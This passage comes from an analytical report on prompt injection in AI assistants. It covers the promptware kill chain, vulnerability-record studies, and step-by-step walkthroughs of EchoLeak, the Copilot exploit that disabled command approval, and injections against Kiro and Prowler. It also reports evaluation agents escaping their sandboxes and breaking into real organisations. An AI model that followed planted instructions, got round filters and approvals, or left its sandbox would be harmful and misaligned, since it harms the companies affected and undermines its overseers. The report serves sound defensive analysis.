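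The remaining risk can still be small, as it is for Tarn's catalogue chatbot. David C advises developers to concentrate on ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and Thacker's main recommendation is the same. They disagree about whether that code fixes the flaw or only limits the damage.

### The counterfactual test

An attack may need several things at once, so looking for a single root cause can be misleading. Analysts can instead use a counterfactual test, in which they change one part of the system and consider whether the attack would still work. They first suppose that the model ignores all injected instructions while everything else stays the same, then keep the model as it is and remove one permission or channel.

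The table shows how both halves apply to Tarn. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which Tarn has added an ordering tool to its website chatbot and the ordering service accepts any price it receives.

| Attack | If the model ignored injected instructions | If Tarn removed a permission or channel |
|---|---|---|
| The price list leaks in an image address | Fails | Fails if the clerk's computer does not load images from unknown addresses |
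| The assistant forwards password-reset emails | Fails | Fails if the assistant cannot send mail |
| A summary gives false bank details | Fails | Works unless the assistant stops reading outsiders' mail |
| A customer buys a pump for $1 | Works, because the customer can send the order straight to the service | Fails if the service looks up the price itself |

The price list would have stayed inside Tarn if the model had not followed the hidden paragraph, because no image address would have contained the list. It would also have stayed there if the integration had not let the computer load the image. The forwarded emails likewise depended on both the model and the software, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

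The false bank details are closer to Thacker's exception. Tarn could prevent them by keeping outsiders' mail away from the assistant, but the assistant is there to read that mail. The clerk could still catch the fraud by phoning the supplier. The $1 pump is the kind of case chasepd has in mind, where the flaw is in the ordering service and the chatbot is only one way to exploit it.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applied the permission half of the test to real software. The experiment used a fixed model output that requested sending a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain, a framework for building agents, carried out the request under its default settings on a simulated merchant system. An added check blocked the identical request because the account was not on the operator's approved list, and it would do so whatever led the model to produce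 the request. This is good evidence that the integration matters, but the experiment could not measure the model's contribution because the model's output never changed. Approved lists also work better for bank accounts than for the wording of a summary.

The test can mislead if an attacker has more than one way to get data out. Suppose Tarn blocks unknown images but still lets the assistant send mail. The original attack fails, but the attacker can rewrite the hidden paragraph to tell the assistant to email the price list instead. To protect the list, Tarn would have to close every route by which the assistant could send it out.

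Tarn can remove a permission and check that it has gone, but nobody can sell it a model that ignores every injection. A more resistant model would only make each attempt less likely to succeed. This difference is a good reason to start with the permissions, as Thacker recommends, but it doesn't mean that the model played no part in the attack.

Saying that an attacker got the price list "through the model" can therefore still be accurate. Tarn gave the assistant its access to the files, but the attacker could use that access only because the model followed the hidden paragraph. In the same sense, people say that an attacker got in through an employee who fell for a phishing email, although the company gave the employee access. The phrase would be misleading for the $1 pump, since the customer could have placed the same order without the chatbot.

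## The view that prompt injection is a way into company systems

Some security researchers think prompt injection has more in common with malware than with SQL injection or phishing. In January 2026 Brodt and colleagues argued that injected text can now do much of what malware does. It can persist after the conversation in which it arrived, receive new instructions from the attacker and copy itself to more victims. They call such text "promptware" and consider the injection only the first step of an attack.

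Brodt and colleagues define promptware as input that exploits a model to cause malicious activity through the application's permissions, so they agree with Thacker that the damage depends on what the application can do. But Thacker sees the injection as a way to deliver an attack on some other flaw, while they see the text as the hostile program and the model as the machine that runs it. Because nobody can reliably keep such text out, they want companies to assume that it will get in and to concentrate on stopping the attack from going further.

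### The seven stages

Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of steps that an attacker works through and a defender can interrupt. Brodt and colleagues first proposed a chain of five stages for promptware, then expanded it to seven in February 2026:

1. **Initial access.** The attacker's text enters the model's context, for example in the title of a calendar invitation.
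2. **Privilege escalation.** The attacker gets the model to do something it would normally refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who ignores the rules.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker has the model work out which files and tools it can reach, then uses the answer to choose the next step.
4. **Persistence.** The attacker makes the instructions survive the conversation, for example by having ChatGPT save them as a "memory" that the software adds to every later conversation.
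5. **Command and control.** The saved instructions make the model keep checking a web page for new orders, which the attacker can change at any time.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads, for example when an email assistant copies the instructions into the messages it drafts and the recipients' assistants read them.
7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker gets what they wanted, such as a secret live video of the victim over Zoom.

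Most of these stages are optional. An attacker can skip privilege escalation if the model would carry out the request anyway, and reconnaissance if they already know the application. Only command and control needs persistence. Lateral movement makes an attack bigger or more severe, but many attacks succeed without it. Initial access and actions on objective are the only stages that appear in every case Brodt and colleagues reviewed.

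This weakens the comparison with a chain, because blocking an optional stage may not stop the attack. If Tarn wiped its assistant's memory every night, the assistant could still leak the price list the first time it read the hidden paragraph.

The comparison with malware is more useful for cleaning up after an attack. An injected email affects the assistant only when the assistant retrieves it, and newer messages gradually push it down the search results, while a saved memory affects every conversation. If Tarn deleted the hostile email, any memory created from it would remain, so someone would have to check for that too.

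### The 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues recorded which stages appeared in 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. By a count of their main table, 22 went through four or more stages, and none went through more than five. They give the number with four or more as at least 21 in their abstract and at least 15 in their introduction. The figure of 15 matches the table's count for 2025–26 alone.

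None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025–26. The average number of stages rose from 2.7 to 3.8 and then to 4.0. Most of the increase, which Brodt and colleagues see as steady, came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figures cover only three attacks. A worm that spread through email assistants had already reached five stages in March 2024, and no later attack in the table had more.

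The cases are also not a random sample. Researchers tend to publish attacks that do something new, so the chains in published cases could get longer over time even if the typical attack had not changed. The products changed as well. Seven of the 21 cases from 2025–26 involve coding assistants, which Brodt and colleagues think attract attacks because they can run code and reach sensitive credentials.

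A simple attack can involve many stages. If Brodt and colleagues had included the theft of Tarn's price list, the email's arrival would count as initial access and the leak as an action on objective. In similar cases they list overriding the model's instructions as privilege escalation, and they count an email that stays in a searchable mailbox as persistent, so a single paragraph of white text would score four stages. They give the same score to EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, where they list Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved material as privilege escalation.

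The table below sorts the 36 cases into the five levels of reach, based on the outcome that Brodt and colleagues list for each. A few cases could arguably go one level higher or lower.

| Furthest level | Cases | Cases with four or more stages | Cases with five stages | Examples of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Altered text | 4 | 1 | 0 | False or forbidden answers |
| 2. Data the application can read | 18 | 11 | 4 | Stolen emails, customer records and credentials |
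| 3. Actions with its permissions | 9 | 7 | 5 | A transfer of funds, changes to a database, control of smart-home devices |
| 4. Code run on a machine | 5 | 3 | 0 | Remote code execution |
| 5. Access to other systems in the network | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Half of the cases end in stolen data and only four stop at altered text, so they give little support to the view that injection mainly affects what a model says. The number of stages has little to do with how far an attack gets. None of the nine five-stage attacks has code execution as its listed outcome, and two of the five attacks that do needed only three stages. Code execution became more common over time, with no cases in 2023, one in 2024 and four in 2025–26.

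Those five cases are the best evidence in the review that injection can give an attacker a way into a network. In two of them, attacks on an Anthropic computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, the injected text led to the installation of an ordinary remote-control program. After that, the attacker no longer needed the model. Brodt and colleagues point out that code execution "may start a new kill chain unrelated to promptware's kill chain". If the machine belonged to a company and connected to its other systems, this would be initial access in the conventional sense, and the rest of the intrusion could proceed like any other, though no outcome in the table goes that far.

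Almost all the cases are demonstrations. Johann Rehberger, who found the DeepSeek flaw, carried out 12 of the 36. Ben Nassi, one of the review's four authors, co-wrote the studies behind three more, and security companies published another 15. Three of the remaining six are academic papers. The clearest case of someone losing money is Freysa, a contest in which players tried to persuade an AI agent to release a pot of cryptocurrency. The 482nd attempt won about $47,000. The review also mentions a cryptocurrency theft in connection with a Guardian test of ChatGPT's search tool, but none of the 36 entries is a criminal break-in at a company.

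The demonstrations still deserve to be taken seriously because many of them worked on products that companies were using. They show that an attack was possible at the time, but a list of published research cannot show how often criminals try such attacks or succeed.

### Two meanings of lateral movement

Brodt and colleagues found lateral movement in 11 of the 36 cases. They count any spread to further agents, users, applications or systems, whereas the term conventionally covers only moves from one compromised machine or account to others, so the 11 cases may not all involve attackers moving through networks.

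In four of the 11 cases, the attacker spread by using permissions the application already had. In the calendar attack, for example, the lateral movement was Google's assistant opening Zoom on the victim's own device. In the other seven cases, the attack spread through things that AI systems share or pass on, including emails, code repositories, messages between agents, and application output that other applications read. One attack began with a GitHub issue and ended in the victim's Gmail, because the same browser agent could use both.

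This sort of spread can still do a lot of damage. If the purchasing clerk's assistant at Tarn copied the hidden paragraph into a message to the finance director, the director's assistant, which can read files that the clerk's cannot, might follow it too. The attacker would have reached new data without logging in to another machine. As Brodt and colleagues put it, one injection could now compromise many systems instead of one. But each assistant would be limited to its own tools and permissions, and the attacker would not have a program running on either computer.

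Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, uses the term "AI-induced lateral movement" for an attack closer to the conventional meaning of lateral movement. An attacker has already broken into one weak part of a company's cloud system by ordinary means and cannot get any further over the network, but can edit the labels on the company's servers. The attacker hides instructions in a label and waits for a security engineer's AI assistant to read it. The assistant has more access than the attacker, who can try to use it to get further into the system.

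An attacker would use this kind of injection after breaking in, to move through the network rather than to enter it. Orca tested it on Prowler, an open-source tool for checking cloud security, by planting instructions in a server label. The instructions got Prowler's assistant to talk like a pirate, list its tools and run a harmless one that lists cloud providers. Orca warns that the technique could lead to stolen credentials and remote code execution, but these tests did not demonstrate either.

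### What more capable agents could do

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker had to plan ahead. Whoever emails Tarn's assistant cannot see the company's network and has to guess which tools the assistant has. A more capable agent might need only a goal and could look for weaknesses itself. Brodt and colleagues anticipate this by describing a reconnaissance stage in which the attacker uses the model's own reasoning to choose the next step in an unfamiliar application. Permissions would then be a less reliable limit, because an agent that can find a software flaw or an exposed password may gain access that nobody meant to give it.

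Several AI companies have since found that their agents can break into real systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models taking a hacking test had escaped an isolated research environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. On the way, they moved between machines inside OpenAI's research environment, which is lateral movement in the conventional sense. No outside attacker had hijacked the models, but OpenAI concluded that messages they left for one another had led some agents away from their assigned goal.

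That incident prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Each model had instructions to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the first three incidents the models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. One used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

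In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) dates the tests to May. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, agents acted against real targets in 10 of 122 attempts, but the technical report that Willison quotes describes these efforts as unsuccessful.

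These incidents show that current agents can find weaknesses in real systems and combine them without a person directing each step, but not that an outsider can make a company's agent do so by injecting text. Bruce Schneier, who also co-wrote the promptware review, uses a separate name for what happened in the tests, "genie behavior", in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

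The agents in the tests already had orders to attack something. An injection would have to turn an agent from an ordinary task, such as summarising mail, to hacking, and the agent's training should make it more likely to refuse. The testers had also switched off some of the usual protections, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes its own conditions as "deliberately permissive". The models also had plenty of time, as Anthropic reports roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work in each of its runs.

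The normal protections appear to make a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Anthropic found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in detail. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

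A prompt injection is an outsider's attempt to make an agent go beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction measures how often agents do this when no outsider is trying to make them, so it may overstate the protection against a hostile email. Filters that look for hacking could still help, because they can block an attack regardless of who asked for it. They would be less useful against an instruction to forward a few messages, which looks like normal work.

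How much an agent's skill adds to the risk also depends on where a company uses it. A coding agent often has a command line, access to credentials and hours to work. An attacker who hijacked one on a company machine would already be at the fourth level, and a capable model might find its own way to the fifth. Tarn's mail assistant has no tool that runs code or connects to other machines, so a better model would not let it hack the payroll server, though it could write the finance director a more convincing request for a payment.

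## Whether exploits need the model: what vulnerability records show

Researchers can use vulnerability records to compare the three views on flaws in real software, not only on attacks chosen for demonstration. A reported flaw in published software usually receives a CVE number, which identifies it in public databases. Its entry names the affected versions and the type of weakness, and normally gives a severity score out of 10. Researchers can read enough of these entries for AI software to work out how many of the flaws an attacker could exploit without involving a language model.

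### How many flaws need the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, studied all 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. They searched three public databases for flaws in each component and found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five researchers then reviewed the records by hand for what the paper calls "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that cannot be exploited without involving the model. Only 41 of the 2,888 qualified, or 1.4%. In an earlier dataset of 1,229 flaws, 11 qualified, or 0.9%.

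These percentages depend heavily on which flaws are counted. The first version of the paper counted a flaw if the model was the attack's entry point, a link that carried the attack to the vulnerable component, or the final target. That definition covered 205 flaws, or 7.1%. The model was most often the target, so the count included attacks that made a model misbehave without compromising the computer it ran on. The revised paper's narrower definition cut the total by 80%.

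The percentages also depend on which software was counted. Huntr's components include web servers, file formats and general machine-learning libraries, many of which never handle a prompt. The earlier dataset, from *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025), is broader still. It covers 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and every library they used, directly or through other libraries. The library with the most critical flaws, 36, was pillow, which processes images. A flaw in pillow can affect a photo-sharing website as easily as a chatbot. The low percentages therefore reflect how much conventional code AI applications contain, and don't measure what share of attacks on an assistant like Tarn's would need the model.

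Ma and colleagues sort the 41 flaws by what the surrounding software does with the model's output. The software may run the output as code, send it to a database as a query, use it to take an action through a tool, display it on a page, or parse it to extract values. Vanna, a library that draws charts from data, ran whatever charting code the model returned, so an attacker who could influence the model could run system commands. In LangChain, an injection could make the model write a query that gave the attacker control of a connected database.

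All five kinds involve ordinary software that trusts what the model wrote, which fits Thacker's argument that the application turns an injection into damage. But the attacks also fail if the model never writes anything hostile, so by the counterfactual test they need both the software and the model. Ma and colleagues did not measure how often current models would produce hostile output. They tested repairs with hostile outputs prepared in advance, and treated how to get a model to produce them as out of scope.

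Flaws that need the model are rare in these records, but they tend to be serious. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of the 41 flaws, or 21, are critical, meaning they score at least 9. The paper's abstract puts this share 15.5% and 30.3% above those of comparison groups, but the body gives gaps of 28.8% and 35.1%. The 2025 dataset at least supports the direction of the difference, since 207 of its 1,229 flaws, or 17%, were critical. With only 41 flaws, though, reclassifying one would move the 51.2% by more than two points.

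### Familiar weaknesses in new software

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 advisories. These carried 99 CWE labels, but they found no new type of code-level weakness specific to language models. Code injection was the most common label, with 24 occurrences. Command injection and unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds stored data without checking it, had 22 each. The CWE entry for prompt injection was not among the ten most common.

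A CWE label identifies the programming mistake but not how an attacker reaches it. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model is involved, so a command injection that starts with a prompt can look the same as one that starts with a web form. To tell them apart, Shifat and colleagues excluded 35 advisories for packages with little connection to language models, drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260, and labelled them by hand using OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications.

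Supply chain risk appeared in 44 of the 100 advisories, excessive agency in 20 and prompt injection in 18. The figures overlap because 37 advisories received more than one label. OWASP's supply chain category covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, but Shifat and colleagues applied it broadly. For example, six of the advisories with that label involved services that did not require authentication. The 44% is therefore not the share of cases in which attackers had tampered with a package.

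The overlaps between labels are more useful for deciding between the three views. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, ten were also labeled as excessive agency and ten as improper output handling, which means using the model's output without checking it. Seven had both additional labels, so 13 of the 18 had at least one. Most of these advisories therefore describe both an injection and a failure in the software around the model.

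The next table shows how much the share of flaws involving the model varies with what researchers count.

| Records | Flaws or advisories | How many involve the model |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries behind Hugging Face applications, from Ma and colleagues' 2025 dataset | 1,229 | 11 (0.9%) that need it |
| Components on Huntr, revised definition, from Ma and colleagues (2026) | 2,888 | 41 (1.4%) that need it |
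| The same components, first definition | 2,888 | 205 (7.1%) where it plays any of three parts |
| Advisories for packages used with language models, from Shifat and colleagues | 100 | 18 (18%) with a prompt injection label |

The last row covers the software closest to what a company would call an AI application. The 100 advisories are a random sample of 260, so the share among all 260 is probably between about 12% and 24%. Even in this group, most of the recorded flaws have no prompt injection label.

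Reports about a single agent show a similar mixture. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about the security of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. It assigns them 521 CWE labels of 59 types, most often for access control failures, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. In one reconstructed example, which requires no injection by an attacker, a user asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent reads a configuration file and repeats the passwords in its reply. Akhond and colleagues treat the posts and issues as reports of concerns and did not confirm that each one was exploitable.

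### Two flaws compared

Two flaws in AI software can each let an attacker run code on a machine, the fourth level of reach. Only one of them needs the model to be exploited.

CVE-2025-46725 affects Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models. One of Langroid's agents answers questions about collections of documents, and some answers require a calculation. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-46725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the agent passed the calculation in its query plan to a function that evaluates text as a command. An attack would go like this:

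1. The attacker gives the application text designed to influence the calculation.
2. The model writes a query plan, with the attacker's commands in the place meant for the calculation.
3. Langroid passes that part of the plan to the evaluating function without checking it properly.
4. The function runs the commands on the machine hosting the application.

The exploit needs the model's output to carry the attacker's commands to the function, but it may not need the model to follow an injected instruction. If the application is open to the public, the attacker can be an ordinary user, and writing the calculation that a user asks for is part of the agent's job. A model that ignored every instruction hidden in documents might still pass on a harmful calculation that a user typed.

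CVE-2024-11394 is in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024) describes a flaw in how the library handles model files. A file of this kind stores data that the library must turn back into working objects, and a hostile file can make the library run code as it does so. The steps are different:

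1. The attacker prepares a malicious model file.
2. Someone opens the file, or visits a malicious page.
3. The library rebuilds the stored data without checking it properly.
4. The attacker's code runs with the permissions of the person who opened the file.

The attack requires no prompt and no output from a language model, only a file presented as a model. It could succeed before a model had answered a question, so a model that resisted every injection would not prevent it. The attack is much closer to opening an infected attachment than to prompt injection, although a list of vulnerabilities in AI software would include both kinds of flaw.

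The Langroid flaw was harder to fix than it first appeared. Version 0.53.15 checked the input to the evaluating function for the most common attacks, and its developers added warnings to the documentation. The same version addressed a similar flaw in an agent that answers questions about tables. OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, describes that flaw as a risk for public-facing applications. OSV's *CVE-2026-25481* records a way around the table agent's fix in February 2026 and attributes it partly to a check that returned "false" for bad input instead of stopping with an error. OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) records another escape in July, with the maximum score of 10. Each time, the developers had tried to make evaluating the model's output safe. Removing the evaluation would have been safer, but the agents use it to do calculations.

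Ma and colleagues found the same conflict when they had AI coding agents repair 101 of the 205 flaws in their first version. The best combination of agent and model, OpenHands running GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 53% on its first attempt. No combination fixed more than eight of the 28 flaws related to prompt injection. One agent repaired Vanna but restricted the code so much that ordinary charts stopped working. Another changed only how the LlamaIndex framework labelled the model's database query, which left the flaw open because the program still ran the query. Newer models may do better, but a repair still has to distinguish hostile code from the code the application is meant to run.

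This qualifies the view that the flaw is in the surrounding software. According to the Langroid records, the mistake was in ordinary code, and the fixes did not change the model. But the developers could not simply remove the mistake, as they could with SQL injection, because the application was meant to act on text that the model wrote.

### What the records leave out

All of these datasets cover open-source software, mostly packages that developers install. Companies often use hosted assistants, which seldom appear in such records. The supplier fixes these on its own servers, so customers have no package to update and there may be no entry to count. The records also miss mistakes in private applications. If Tarn's developers let the mail assistant send messages to anyone, they would put the company at risk without creating a flaw in any published package.

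This omission favours the view that the surrounding software is to blame. An advisory normally identifies an affected package and the versions that need replacing. That format suits a missing check in Langroid much better than a model's general tendency to follow instructions in outside text, and it suits content problems even less. None of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled concerned misinformation or a leaked system prompt, though they think this may reflect what people report rather than how often the problems occur.

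Researchers who examine whole agents can get a different ranking. *ACaM* (2026), an automated audit that traces routes through agents, found more indirect prompt injection than any other kind of problem, though code execution and exposed secrets were more severe. The method is biased towards injection. Its largest source of false positives was agents reading internal files, which the tool treated as places where an attacker could plant text. An audit that counts every route for outside text will find many more injections than a database that counts faulty packages.

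The totals also depend on how much attention a product receives. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines 470 advisories for that one product, more than Shifat and colleagues found in a year of searching for language-model terms across GitHub. A long list may mean a program is badly written, or that many people are looking for its flaws and its developers publish the findings.

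Severity scores also have limits, because the same flaw can be rated differently under different versions of the standard scoring system. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the Langroid flaw as 9.8 (critical) under version 3 and 8.1 (high) under version 4, so a study that used the newer score would count one fewer critical flaw. The version 4 score also takes into account whether anyone has reported exploitation, and GitHub marked exploitation of this flaw as unreported.

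Attackers never use many of the flaws that researchers publish, so a count of flaws doesn't measure break-ins. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will attempt to exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Docker Scout's *CVE-2024-11394* gives the Transformers flaw a probability of about 65%, while Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-46725* gives the Langroid flaw about 0.4%. EPSS scores change over time, and these two may come from different dates, but the flaw that needs no model had a much higher score, even though Hugging Face at first rejected the report of it. Both scores predict only attempts, and neither is evidence that anyone used the flaw to get into a company.

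## How far demonstrated attacks reach, and what each one needed

A vulnerability record identifies the faulty component but usually omits how an attacker got text to it and what else had to go wrong. Researchers have traced some attacks on working products in much more detail. Four of these demonstrations targeted an office assistant, two code editors and a cloud security tool.

### Taking data through an office assistant

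Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only a company's own staff can use it, but anyone can send those staff an email. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim used this to build EchoLeak, an attack that takes data out of Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim's account of the steps:

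1. **The email arrives.** Microsoft used a classifier to check incoming text for prompt injections. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI.
2. **Copilot retrieves the email.** This happens when the employee asks a question and the software looks for relevant material. Aim divided a long email into sections on topics such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each, so that the email would match many different questions.
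3. **The model follows the instructions.** It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and puts it into the web address of an image. It also avoids mentioning the email, because the email asks the reader not to refer to it.
4. **The address gets through the output filter.** Copilot removed links and images that pointed to outside sites, but the filter recognised only the usual way of writing them. Aim used a less common form that the page displayed just as well.
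5. **The browser loads the image.** The page accepted images only from approved sites, which should have kept the browser from contacting Aim's server. But one approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request. The image address pointed to that service, which passed the data on.

EchoLeak is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved it. The attacker could then take only what was in the model's context, such as the chat history and the files fetched for the question. EchoLeak therefore reached the second level, data the application can read. The attack copied data and altered none of it, although Ravia claims a "complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity". Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US vulnerability database scored it 7.5, according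 to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published it, and reported no known attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), which draws on public accounts of the repair, describes two changes to the integration: Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images out of incoming outside material, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts.

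If the model had ignored the email's instructions, nothing would have leaked. Removing the Teams service from the approved list would have stopped the version described above, but Aim had two others. One went through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, and required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The other displayed a link for the employee to click. All three depended on the less common way of writing links, so a filter that recognised it would have stopped them all. Reddy and Gujral expect that a stricter limit on images would have prevented the leak and that labelling outside text for the model would not have, but they base this on reasoning, not experiments.

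EchoLeak got past more defences than earlier attacks, but Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### Running code on a developer's machine

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside Microsoft's editor VS Code. Its agent mode can edit files and run commands, and it normally asks the developer for approval before running a command. In June 2025 Johann Rehberger reported a way to turn off this approval step (CVE-2025-53773).

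The attacker could put instructions in a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue (a public report or request attached to a software project). When the developer asked Copilot about that material, the attacker's instructions made Copilot add a line to the project's settings file that let it use every tool without approval. Copilot could already edit project files without asking the developer for permission, and the new setting took effect immediately, so it could then run any command the attacker wanted. According to *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, the attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. Rehberger first made Copilot open the calculator, a standard harmless proof that an attack works, and then had it download a program that put the machine under remote control.

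The editor let developers keep or undo each change, but it had already saved the change to disk when it showed it to them, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*. A GitHub researcher used this weakness to alter the command that starts one of the agent's tool servers, and the calculator opened before anyone could review the change.

This attack reaches the fourth level, running code on a machine, which would count as initial access on a networked company computer. However, the attacker needs the developer to bring the text into the editor, so the CVE entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), classes the attack as local and requiring user interaction. The entry also includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation.

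Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025 by making the agent ask the user before changing sensitive files such as the settings. GitHub also stopped the agent from editing files outside the open project, but that alone would not have blocked Rehberger's attack, because the settings file was inside the project. Both changes were to the integration between the editor and the model. GitHub's researcher had found that text in tool results could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and considered this outside VS Code's control because the editor works with many companies' models.

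The attack fails if the model ignores the planted text or if the agent cannot change the settings without approval. Enforcing that approval has been difficult. *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat* (ahacker1, 2026) describes a flaw in one of Copilot's editing tools that let the agent write to protected files without the new confirmation. In that attack, a project's maintainer starts the agent from an issue, and Copilot carries out the instructions in the issue on a cloud virtual machine. Willison reports that Rehberger later showed that two coding agents on the same computer can change each other's settings. A rule against an agent editing its own settings would not prevent this.

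### A similar route in a newer editor

Amazon's code editor Kiro had a comparable flaw, which the security company Mindgard disclosed in August 2026. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports that the attack worked on version 0.7.45 for Windows. The developer had to open a malicious project through its workspace file, not its folder, and then send the agent a message, which could say anything.

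Text in the project got Kiro's agent to read sensitive information on the computer and write it into the editor's configuration. Both steps, reading a file and writing one, are routine for a coding agent. The data left only when another part of Kiro acted on the altered configuration and sent a network request containing the information. That part was Powers, a feature that packages tool servers with instructions for using them. Marking the project as untrusted did not stop the attack. In VS Code, by contrast, opening a project in restricted mode disables Copilot's chat.

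This attack reached the second level. It would fail if the model ignored the project's instructions, if the agent needed approval to change the configuration, or if the editor asked before contacting a new address. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.140, released in January 2026, months before the disclosure. A spokesperson confirmed the fix but did not explain what had changed. The fix came in an editor update, and Mindgard traced the flaw to how the editor's parts worked together, so Amazon probably changed that integration.

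Amazon has had to fix several versions of this problem. Mindgard had earlier found that project instructions could make Kiro put the contents of a local file into an image address, the same route EchoLeak used to send data out. In June 2026 Amazon fixed a more serious flaw, with a severity score of 8.8, in which a web page could make Kiro rewrite its own tool configuration and run the attacker's commands. It closely resembled the Copilot flaw that Microsoft had patched ten months earlier. Each repair seems to have closed one route but left the agent able to write to files that the editor would later act on.

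### A label that a security assistant reads

Orca Security's attack on Prowler, a cloud security tool, assumes an intruder who has already broken into a program that tracks cloud costs and can use it to hide instructions in server labels. Orca's researchers did not test the break-in. They installed Prowler themselves, gave it read access to the servers in a demonstration account, and wrote the instructions into the labels.

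The labels changed how the assistant talked and made it run one harmless tool. That call technically puts the attack at the third level, but the results appeared on the user's screen, so an intruder would not have received them. An intruder would still have needed a tool that changed something or sent data out.

A more practical use might be to deceive the security engineer. Orca notes that a label can make the assistant recommend a false link to Prowler's documentation. This needs no tool, and the engineer may have more access than the assistant.

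Orca reports no change by Prowler's developers. Its recommendations include changing the integration to give assistants fewer permissions and hide free text from the model. It also recommends having a second model inspect what the first one reads. The attack would fail if the model ignored the label or never saw it. Removing the tool would prevent the tool call, but the model could still talk like a pirate or present the false link.

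Orca also describes a hypothetical version for Open Mercato, a business management system with an AI assistant. An attacker would place an order as a customer and put instructions in the comments, and an employee would later ask the assistant to summarise recent orders. The attacker would not need to break in first, because the public website accepts the text.

The table applies both halves of the counterfactual test to the four attacks.

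| Attack | Where the text entered | Furthest level shown | If the model ignored the text | If one permission or channel were removed | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | 2. Data the application can read | Fails | Fails without the Teams service, but two versions needing the user's help remain | Integration: links and images in outside material |
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | A source file, web page or issue | 4. Code run on a machine | Fails | Fails if changes to settings need approval | Integration: approval for sensitive files |
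| Amazon Kiro | A project's files | 2. Data the application can read | Fails | Fails if changes to the configuration need approval | Probably integration: an editor update |
| Orca's test on Prowler | A server label | 3. One harmless tool call | Fails | The tool call fails without the tool, but false advice remains | No change reported |

The column about the model is less informative than it looks. These attacks are called prompt injections because the model followed planted text, so by definition they fail when it doesn't. The column about permissions is better evidence, because an attack could in principle have worked despite every sensible restriction. Only the false advice in Orca's test comes close to that. The level each attack reached also follows from what the product could do. The one attack that ran code was on an agent with a command line. If the 2025 version of Microsoft 365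 Copilot had no tool for opening a calculator on the victim's computer, no wording could have made it open one.

### Changing the channel and changing the model

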